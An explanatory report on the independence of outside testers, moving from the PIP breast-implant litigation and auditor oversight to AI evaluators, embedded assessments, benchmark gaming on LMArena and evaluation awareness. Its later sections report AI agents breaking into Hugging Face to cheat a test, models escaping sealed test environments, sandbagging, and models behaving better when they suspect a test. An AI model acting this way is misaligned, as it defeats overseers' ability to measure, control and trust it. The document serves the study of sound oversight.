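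Under that directive, a tester owed patients reasonable care even though they had never hired it. The tester could not ignore warning signs, but it did not have to search for fraud on every visit. National law determined whether patients could claim money when the tester failed in this duty.

When a tester's duty depends on warning signs, it can often avoid the duty by not looking, because it finds most of those signs by looking. A tester that never opens the purchasing records won't see that the gel purchases have stopped, and can then truthfully say it had no reason for suspicion. Courts can limit this by asking what a competent tester would have noticed during its normal work, as the French courts eventually did.

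### German and French outcomes

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, according to the case history attached to an earlier order (Bundesgerichtshof, 2016). The court's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) was more favourable to other claimants. It holds that German law on medical devices is meant to protect patients, who may therefore have a claim against a notified body in tort (the law of wrongs between people who have no contract). MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020), a summary by the device industry's association, confirms that the court rejected any claim under the contract. German patients can now sue, but they still have to prove that the tester broke its duty.

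French courts twice overturned earlier rulings on TÜV Rheinland's liability. A commercial court in Toulon first ordered the company to pay 1,700 women an advance of €3,400 each, and it paid €5.8 million. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found that the company had done nothing wrong, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, so the women faced having to repay the money. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in October 2018, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018).

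Meanwhile a larger group had won advances of €3,000 each in Toulon. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix upheld these for 13,456 women but rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The court had thus reached opposite conclusions about the same tester's audits within six years. Other courts disagreed with it and with each other. An appeal court in Versailles rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden, while one in Paris held TÜV Rheinland liable only from September 2006.

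The Cour de cassation settled the main question in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits from November 2004 onwards. They should therefore have noticed the obvious anomaly of the missing gel purchases and made an unannounced visit. That would have exposed the fraud, because PIP hid the gel only when it knew that auditors were coming. A telephone call to Nusil about the quantities delivered would also have exposed it.

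TÜV Rheinland had objected that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and an auditor would have had to allow for stocks and cancelled orders. These difficulties might excuse missing a shortfall of 20%, but hardly a year without any purchases.

The German and French courts also started from different facts. The German courts assumed that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records and so had seen nothing suspicious. The French courts found that TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department. If both accounts of the law are right, a tester that looks at the records and misses something is worse off than one that never looks. A licensor can remove this incentive not to look by making the records check compulsory.

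The 2023 judgment did not settle how much TÜV Rheinland had to pay. The appeal court in Aix had held it responsible for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have noticed the missing purchases before November 2004. The highest court sent this part of the case to Lyon, and in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have detected the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

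EFE, a Spanish news agency, reported that in January 2026 the court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women, most of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Their lawyer called the ruling the first of a series of decisions expected over two years. EFE says French courts had until then ordered only advance payments, though Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported an order for 13 women that averaged €16,555 each.

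### How much does liability deter?

The victims pursued the tester partly because there was nobody else to pay. PIP went into liquidation within two weeks of the inspection, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, died in 2019 after a conviction for fraud. PIP's insurance covered only harm on French territory. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains that the EU's top court found no unlawful discrimination by nationality in that limit in 2020. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer complained that the company that committed the fraud was missing from the case. Making a tester pay for somebody else's fraud does seem harsh, but if the tester pays nothing, the loss falls on the patients, who had no way of checking the gel.

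A rough calculation shows how the delay weakens the deterrent. If all 13,456 women received the €16,555 average, the total would be about €223 million. Thirteen cases are a small basis for this estimate, but an order of magnitude is enough here. The tester could first have spotted the missing purchases in November 2004. At the discount factor of 0.9 used for the laboratory example, a payment in January 2026 would then have been worth only 11% of its face value, or about €24 million. If the tester also thought there was only a 2% chance that anyone would find out, the expected cost of skipping the check would have been about €0.5 million. The advances and years of legal fees raise the real cost, but insurance lowers it. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, so an insurer may pay most of the bill unless the policy has a low limit.

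Victims also need evidence, and the tester often holds it. Prescrire, a French medical journal, reports that GMED, a French notified body, refused to release data on a device because of its contract with the manufacturer and its duty of secrecy. A criminal investigation revealed the records of PIP's gel purchases. Without such an investigation, a patient with a faulty device would have much less evidence to show a court.

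### Losing the licence

A licensor can act faster than a court because it does not have to assess anyone's injuries. Yet TÜV Rheinland is still a notified body for medical devices. Withdrawing a tester's designation would affect every manufacturer that relies on its certificates, including those that did nothing wrong, and the patients who use their devices.

A regulator that judges the evidence itself can stop accepting a laboratory's work. Medical device makers often pay outside laboratories to test, for example, whether a material irritates tissue. In February 2024 the FDA warned device makers that it was seeing more unreliable data from such laboratories, including many in China and India. That September it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute of Soochow University. In May 2025 it said it would reject all study data from both until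 they had dealt with its concerns.

Some of the laboratories' results matched those of other studies. The FDA is well placed to spot this because it receives reports on many companies' devices, while each company usually sees only its own. As in the Semler case, the laboratories' clients have to pay for new tests.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the approval of phones, routers and other radio equipment in the United States, has instead acted against testers because of who owns or controls them. In May 2025 it adopted rules against laboratories and certifiers that it considers untrustworthy, such as those owned or controlled by companies on its list of security threats or by governments that the United States treats as foreign adversaries. In September 2025 it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it linked to the Chinese government.

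It is much easier to establish who owns a laboratory than to prove that a report is false, so the FCC can act before anyone is harmed. But the rule also removes laboratories that test accurately, and it does nothing about careless laboratories whose owners are acceptable. It could also cause a shortage of laboratories, since the FCC estimates that about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States are tested in China.

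### Europe's reform and the shortage of testers

After the PIP scandal, the European Union demanded more of its notified bodies and supervised them more closely. In 2013 the Commission urged the bodies to make unannounced audits, and teams from several countries began to assess the bodies jointly. Regulation 2017/745, which replaced the old directive in May 2021, made both measures mandatory.

A notified body must now normally audit a manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must arrive without notice and test a sample of devices or a sample taken from the production line. For the highest-risk devices, it must also, where appropriate, check that the quantities of materials bought or made match the number of finished devices. Nobody made this comparison at PIP in 2004. The check no longer depends on a warning sign, so a tester gains nothing by not looking for one.

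The regulation also addresses capture. The lead auditor should generally stop auditing a manufacturer after three years. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must declare any application it withdrew or another body refused. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

National authorities still designate notified bodies, but experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess each applicant. The national authority must then check each notified body at least once a year, with a full reassessment after three years and every fourth year after that.

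Every existing notified body had to apply again under these rules. About 80 existed around the time of the scandal, but only about 20 held the new designation when the regulation took effect. Some had failed earlier assessments or decided the work was no longer worth the cost, and the British ones dropped out when the United Kingdom left the EU. By 2025 the number had risen to about 50.

The remaining bodies could not keep up with applications. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. Many manufacturers waited more than a year for a decision, and some planned to withdraw older devices that did not earn enough to justify the expense. In 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline for devices with old certificates to the end of 2027 for those with the highest risk and the end of 2028 for the others.

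So for several years the stricter rules helped keep on sale devices that testers had approved under the earlier ones. Prescrire had predicted that the notified bodies' new powers would take years to have an effect, but the shortage of testers also made each one harder to replace and, as with the four large accounting firms, harder to punish. A licensor that wants to raise its standards should first make sure enough testers can meet them, or phase the standards in by risk so that the few good testers assess implants before bandages.

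In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Among other things, certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review devices at intervals that depend on the risk. This would free their staff for new applications, but a change in a product could go unnoticed for longer. The case for the proposal is therefore stronger if unannounced visits and sampling continue.

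### Inspecting the inspectors

A supervisor that inspects testers can find poor work before anyone is injured. American company auditors have had such a supervisor since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year it inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the faults it finds in those audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

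A diplomatic dispute provides a good test of whether inspecting auditors improves their work. Foreign accounting firms with clients listed in the United States fall under the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared firms that the board could inspect with firms that it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before the inspections began, so national habits are an unlikely explanation.

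Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, relied on the regime having reached different companies at different times. Once it applied to a company's auditor, investors reacted more strongly to the company's earnings news, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Investors could be wrong, though, and no one in either study audited the companies a second time, as the back-checkers did with pollution in Gujarat.

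Inspection also reduced the number of auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms left the market after the 2002 law. The firms that left had been worse on average, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive. The loss of capacity seems to have done more good than harm, probably because many other firms could take over the work, which was not true of notified bodies in Europe.

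Testers can also deceive the people who inspect them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four large accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. They then went back over the working papers for those audits to improve them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. PIP similarly used advance knowledge of inspections to remove the gel from its factory before each visit. In both cases, the remedy is for inspectors to choose their sample late and tell as few people as possible.

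### When harm is rare or slow

TÜV Rheinland argued in court that PIP's implants gave little cause for alarm. Citing a report by the French health authorities, it said that about 0.04% had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. If a bad gel had doubled this rate to 0.08%, a regulator would expect eight ruptures among 10,000 implants instead of four, but about one sound product in 20 would reach eight by chance. A licensor that withdrew licences on such evidence would punish many honest testers, but waiting for better evidence would leave the product on sale.

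It can also be harder to hold a tester responsible when harm appears long after the test. An auditor who missed a problem with an implant's gel may have retired by the time the implant ruptures, and the manufacturer may have changed the product since the test. The tester can then argue, as TÜV SÜD does about the dam at Brumadinho, that its certificate did not cause the damage.

A rare but very large harm can also exceed what the tester owns, and beyond that point a larger liability does not make the tester more careful. Compulsory insurance would at least compensate more of the victims, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to check the tester's work. But insurers would struggle to price a kind of accident that has never happened.

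Inspections suffer least from these problems, because an inspector can notice within the same year that an auditor failed to compare gel purchases with implants. But someone has to know in advance which checks matter, and the EU learned which ones matter for breast implants from the PIP case.

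## How independent are the organisations that test AI systems now?

Most outside testers of AI models are unlicensed and work under contracts they negotiate separately with each developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A tester may lose its reputation if it disappoints the public, but it may also lose access to a developer's next model if it annoys that developer.

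### Who the testers are and who funds them

The best-known tester is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which has evaluated models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for years. According to its website, METR is funded mainly by donations, with some money from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a large number of free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR uses tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that stopped supplying them would therefore make METR's other work more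 expensive too.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes among its outside testers. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. It also sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and any developer that bought it would be Apollo's customer as well as a subject of its tests. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, is a venture-backed security company. A company that depends on selling security tests to AI developers has the usual client-pays problem.

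Taxpayers fund UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither needs developers' fees. But both rely on voluntary agreements for access, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows how this can limit testing. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. The public had to take OpenAI's word for it, even though a capable tester with no commercial tie to the company had been involved.

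### Too few clients

If a tester has four clients that pay it equally, each provides 25% of its income. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when one publicly traded audit client keeps providing more than 15% of a firm's fees. The tester would need seven equal clients to stay below that threshold, since each client's share would be 16.7% with six and 14.3% with seven.

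There may not be seven such companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists six whose executives signed a White House accord in September 2026 and promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. A tester that all six hired on equal terms would get about 17% of its income from each, which is still above 15%. It could get below 15% by taking other work, such as testing the systems that banks and hospitals build on these models.

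The reputation condition from the laboratory example, pN ≥ q, leads to a similar conclusion. If an honest failure has a 50% chance of losing the client, a tester with four clients stays honest only if the chance of discovery is at least 12.5%, and a tester with seven clients only if it is at least about 7%.

METR and other testers that charge nothing avoid this problem, but they may depend on a few donors instead. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models. Its *Our Funding* says it received $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone. A foundation has less obvious reason than a developer to want a favourable report, unless the people behind it own shares in AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole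 field.

### What an unpaid tester still needs

A tester that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to give it access to its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. For such a tester, π in the honesty condition would stand for the value of future access, which could be worth more than a fee to an organisation whose research and standing depend on seeing unreleased models.

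Testers and developers also recruit the same people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* says that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers. Testers who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. Someone with $500,000 of a developer's shares would lose $50,000 if a harsh report cut the share price by 10%, whoever paid for the report.

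### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI drew criticism in January 2025 for a tie to OpenAI that it had not initially disclosed. In November 2024 it had released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement. Critics complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

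Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on Epoch's test problems, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for permission to tell the mathematicians about the arrangement. Epoch began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and promised to be more open about such arrangements. It now publishes a list of donors who have given $70,000 or more.

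Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but outsiders couldn't rule it out, and Epoch could offer them only a verbal promise. The 50 held-back problems were a better remedy than the apology because they work like a back-check. A model that does much worse on them than on equally hard problems from the main set has probably seen the main set.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of testers, has written a standard for calling an evaluation independent, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist covers, for instance, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding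 Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption of AEF-1 by METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and SecureBio.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through AEF-1 and found several gaps:

- The employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time. It misses someone who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
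- A developer may not control its own evaluator, but the standard does not expressly stop a competitor from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose the competitor's shareholding.
- An evaluator could give his shares in the developer to his sister without any question on the checklist revealing it.
- An evaluator's donors may hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

The first gap has mattered in practice. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this. A rule removing such a person from the project would have done more than a disclosure, and AEF-1 could easily add one. Bak-Coleman also lists future access as a weakness, but a rule about that would be harder to write.

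Testers wrote the AEF-1 standard for themselves, and the Forum's chair is head of governance at Transluce, which uses the standard. Like the impartiality rules for laboratories, AEF-1 allows many conflicts of interest if they are documented, but no public body backs it.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, come in to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They published their findings in August.

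The visit let outsiders examine internal records of an incident that the public would otherwise have known about mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. But even investigators with full access can miss something important if they lack time. In this case there was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

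Independence does not make a tester competent, either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and got into the systems of real organisations. A tester with no tie to any developer could also fail to seal off a test.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

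In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Within a week the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, with more than 100 signatories, on what such evaluators would need. According to the letter, developers should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should control their own reports, see what senior staff doing similar work can see, and have funding that would continue even if their conclusions were unflattering.

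Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, met some of these conditions better than others. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, which looks like the kind of commercial tie the letter warns against. But Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so Anthropic's fees would be far below 15% of it. A limit on the share of revenue from one client would not catch this conflict, because Accenture's interest lies in the partnership and its future sales. Anthropic may also matter more to Faculty's managers than its share of Accenture's revenue suggests.

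In October, Anthropic gave a six-person team from METR what it called employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but thought that six people could not audit a frontier developer (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff.

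### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when major redactions had been made.

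A METR report of November 2026 gives some idea of how redaction works. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, under an arrangement separate from that of the embedded evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

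Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that "we redacted a lot", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, adding to the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, and it would also apply to a government tester's report.

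METR seems to have been free to state its conclusions. Its finding of fast progress may have pleased investors shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market launch, but METR also wrote that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall. Without the missing evidence, readers cannot check either conclusion and have to rely on METR's judgement. Its conflicts of interest, including an evaluator's discussions with Anthropic about a job, therefore matter more than they would if the report included all its data.

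### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, measures that AEF-1's critics had asked for or might have asked for. The table compares the four agreements with Anthropic's two.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Known terms |
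|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic pays; Accenture is also a business partner |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's AI | Six researchers with "employee-level" access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to |
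| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be the most capable ones. It can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's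 board gets the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's terms are similar. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so, which helps readers see where the gaps are but not what the missing evidence contained.

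Goodfire is the least like an independent tester. It studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI will use Goodfire's findings to improve its own training, so thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company it evaluates if that company might one day buy it.

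Critics say that OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her remarks and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

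Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, so an evaluator who depends on them for context could learn less. Transluce's team was due to start in early December, with a longer assessment and broader access planned for early 2027, though the two sides had not yet settled the details.

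## How could an AI developer, or the AI system itself, mislead a tester?

Even an evaluator who works inside a developer's offices will draw the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently in the test than in use. In the car and cladding cases, people at the companies arranged the deception. An AI model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without anyone at the developer wanting it to. Fines and disclosure rules can deter a developer from cheating, but they do little about a model that has misled its developer too.

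### What a developer could do

A developer usually has many versions of a model at once, each trained slightly differently, and could give the tester a different version from the one it releases. A laboratory can measure the heat shield in a doctored heater, but a tester limited to sending a model questions over the internet can examine only its answers.

A developer could also test many versions of a model and report only the result it likes. The developer wants a high score when the test compares models' abilities. But when the test checks whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, a low score counts as a pass, so the developer has a reason to submit a weaker version or make little effort to bring out what the model can do.

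Training on the test is a third method. A model that has seen the questions and answers can repeat the answers without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes test questions.

Finally, a developer can change the product after the test. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and point out that it can happen without any change to the model. The product also includes standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as web search. Relaxing one filter or adding one tool can make the product much riskier. A tester of the public product also learns little about a model that the developer uses only internally, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

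### Llama 4 on LMArena

The best-documented dispute about which version of a model was tested concerns LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, much as chess uses wins and losses to rate players. No law requires a model to score well, but customers and journalists follow the scores.

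In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models. Within days LMArena, which ranks models by human votes, complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the version on the site to appeal to voters (quoted by Simon Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the match-ups, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting. LMArena then added the version that the public could download, which ranked 32nd according to a remark in Michael Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

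Meta had partly disclosed the substitution. Its launch announcement attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" (also quoted by Willison). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, and a spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Mark Zuckerberg later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could come top, and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning (quoted by Willison).

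Critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, called this "simply not true" and said the models' quality was uneven because the services offering them had installed them hastily (VentureBeat, *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). But he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him.

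This is a borderline case of fraud, if the test is whether readers would have drawn the same conclusion had they known what Meta knew. Attentive readers could tell from the word "experimental" that the score belonged to a special version, but not that Meta had tuned that version to please voters.

### Twenty-seven private entries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused LMArena of letting large companies choose their best score. They found 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the launch of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. LMArena did not require these companies to publish the scores. Several authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought LMArena was treating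 Cohere's models unfairly.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to measure how much a second attempt helps. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was statistical noise because the scores' margins of error overlap.

Both sides are right. The two copies scored differently by chance, and a developer that may publish only the higher score benefits from that chance. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value, so a developer that entered 27 identical copies could expect to gain a little over 20 points. Four times as many votes would halve that gain. LMArena estimates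 that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but it deserves little weight. In one place they report an effect of about 100 points for ten variants, and in another about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose.

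Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Two versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is reasonable if the developer then releases the version it picked. Willison objected that the public could have seen from the unpublished scores how well each company was really doing. This objection is much stronger for a safety test, because a regulator would want to know if 26 versions had failed before the 27th passed.

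Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training for the test by training a model on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from the Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena visitors ask, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the gain might be smaller with human voters. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a score without making its model generally better, but not that any company did so.

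### The new rules

LMArena changed its rules after the dispute. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a published score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has retested it. A pre-release score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Developers may still test several variants anonymously and see the results privately.

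The written promise resembles the contractual duty to disclose that Arconic ignored, and by itself it would not stop a determined cheat. The new votes are a better safeguard because they are a back-check on the product people actually use. A safety tester could do the same by repeating a random sample of its tests on the public version, from an account the developer cannot trace to the tester.

### When a model recognises the test

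Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Testers often invent situations, such as a company whose e-mails give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and an invented company can look too tidy to be real. Models' training data also contains a lot of text about AI testing.

A model that recognises a test may behave as usual or more carefully. It may deliberately do badly to avoid triggering a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also attack the test itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

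In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how often an experimental model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. This suggests that ordinary training can make a model more alert to tests even if nobody intends it to. But this was a single run, and other models or scenarios may give quite different figures.

The figure measures what the model wrote while it worked, which is only a rough guide to whether it recognised a test. A model may notice a test without mentioning it, and a developer could lower the figure by training its models not to mention tests, without making the tests any more reliable. A model may also suspect a test during real use. If it had the same suspicion in 20% of conversations with real customers, it could not distinguish tests from real use, and a tester would have less to worry about.

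To learn whether awareness of testing changes a model's behavior, a tester has to compare what the model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't. Apollo and OpenAI made this comparison and found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they suspected a test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks its rules in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the tester will measure a rate of about 1.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, the tester will measure 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in that figure without correcting the error.

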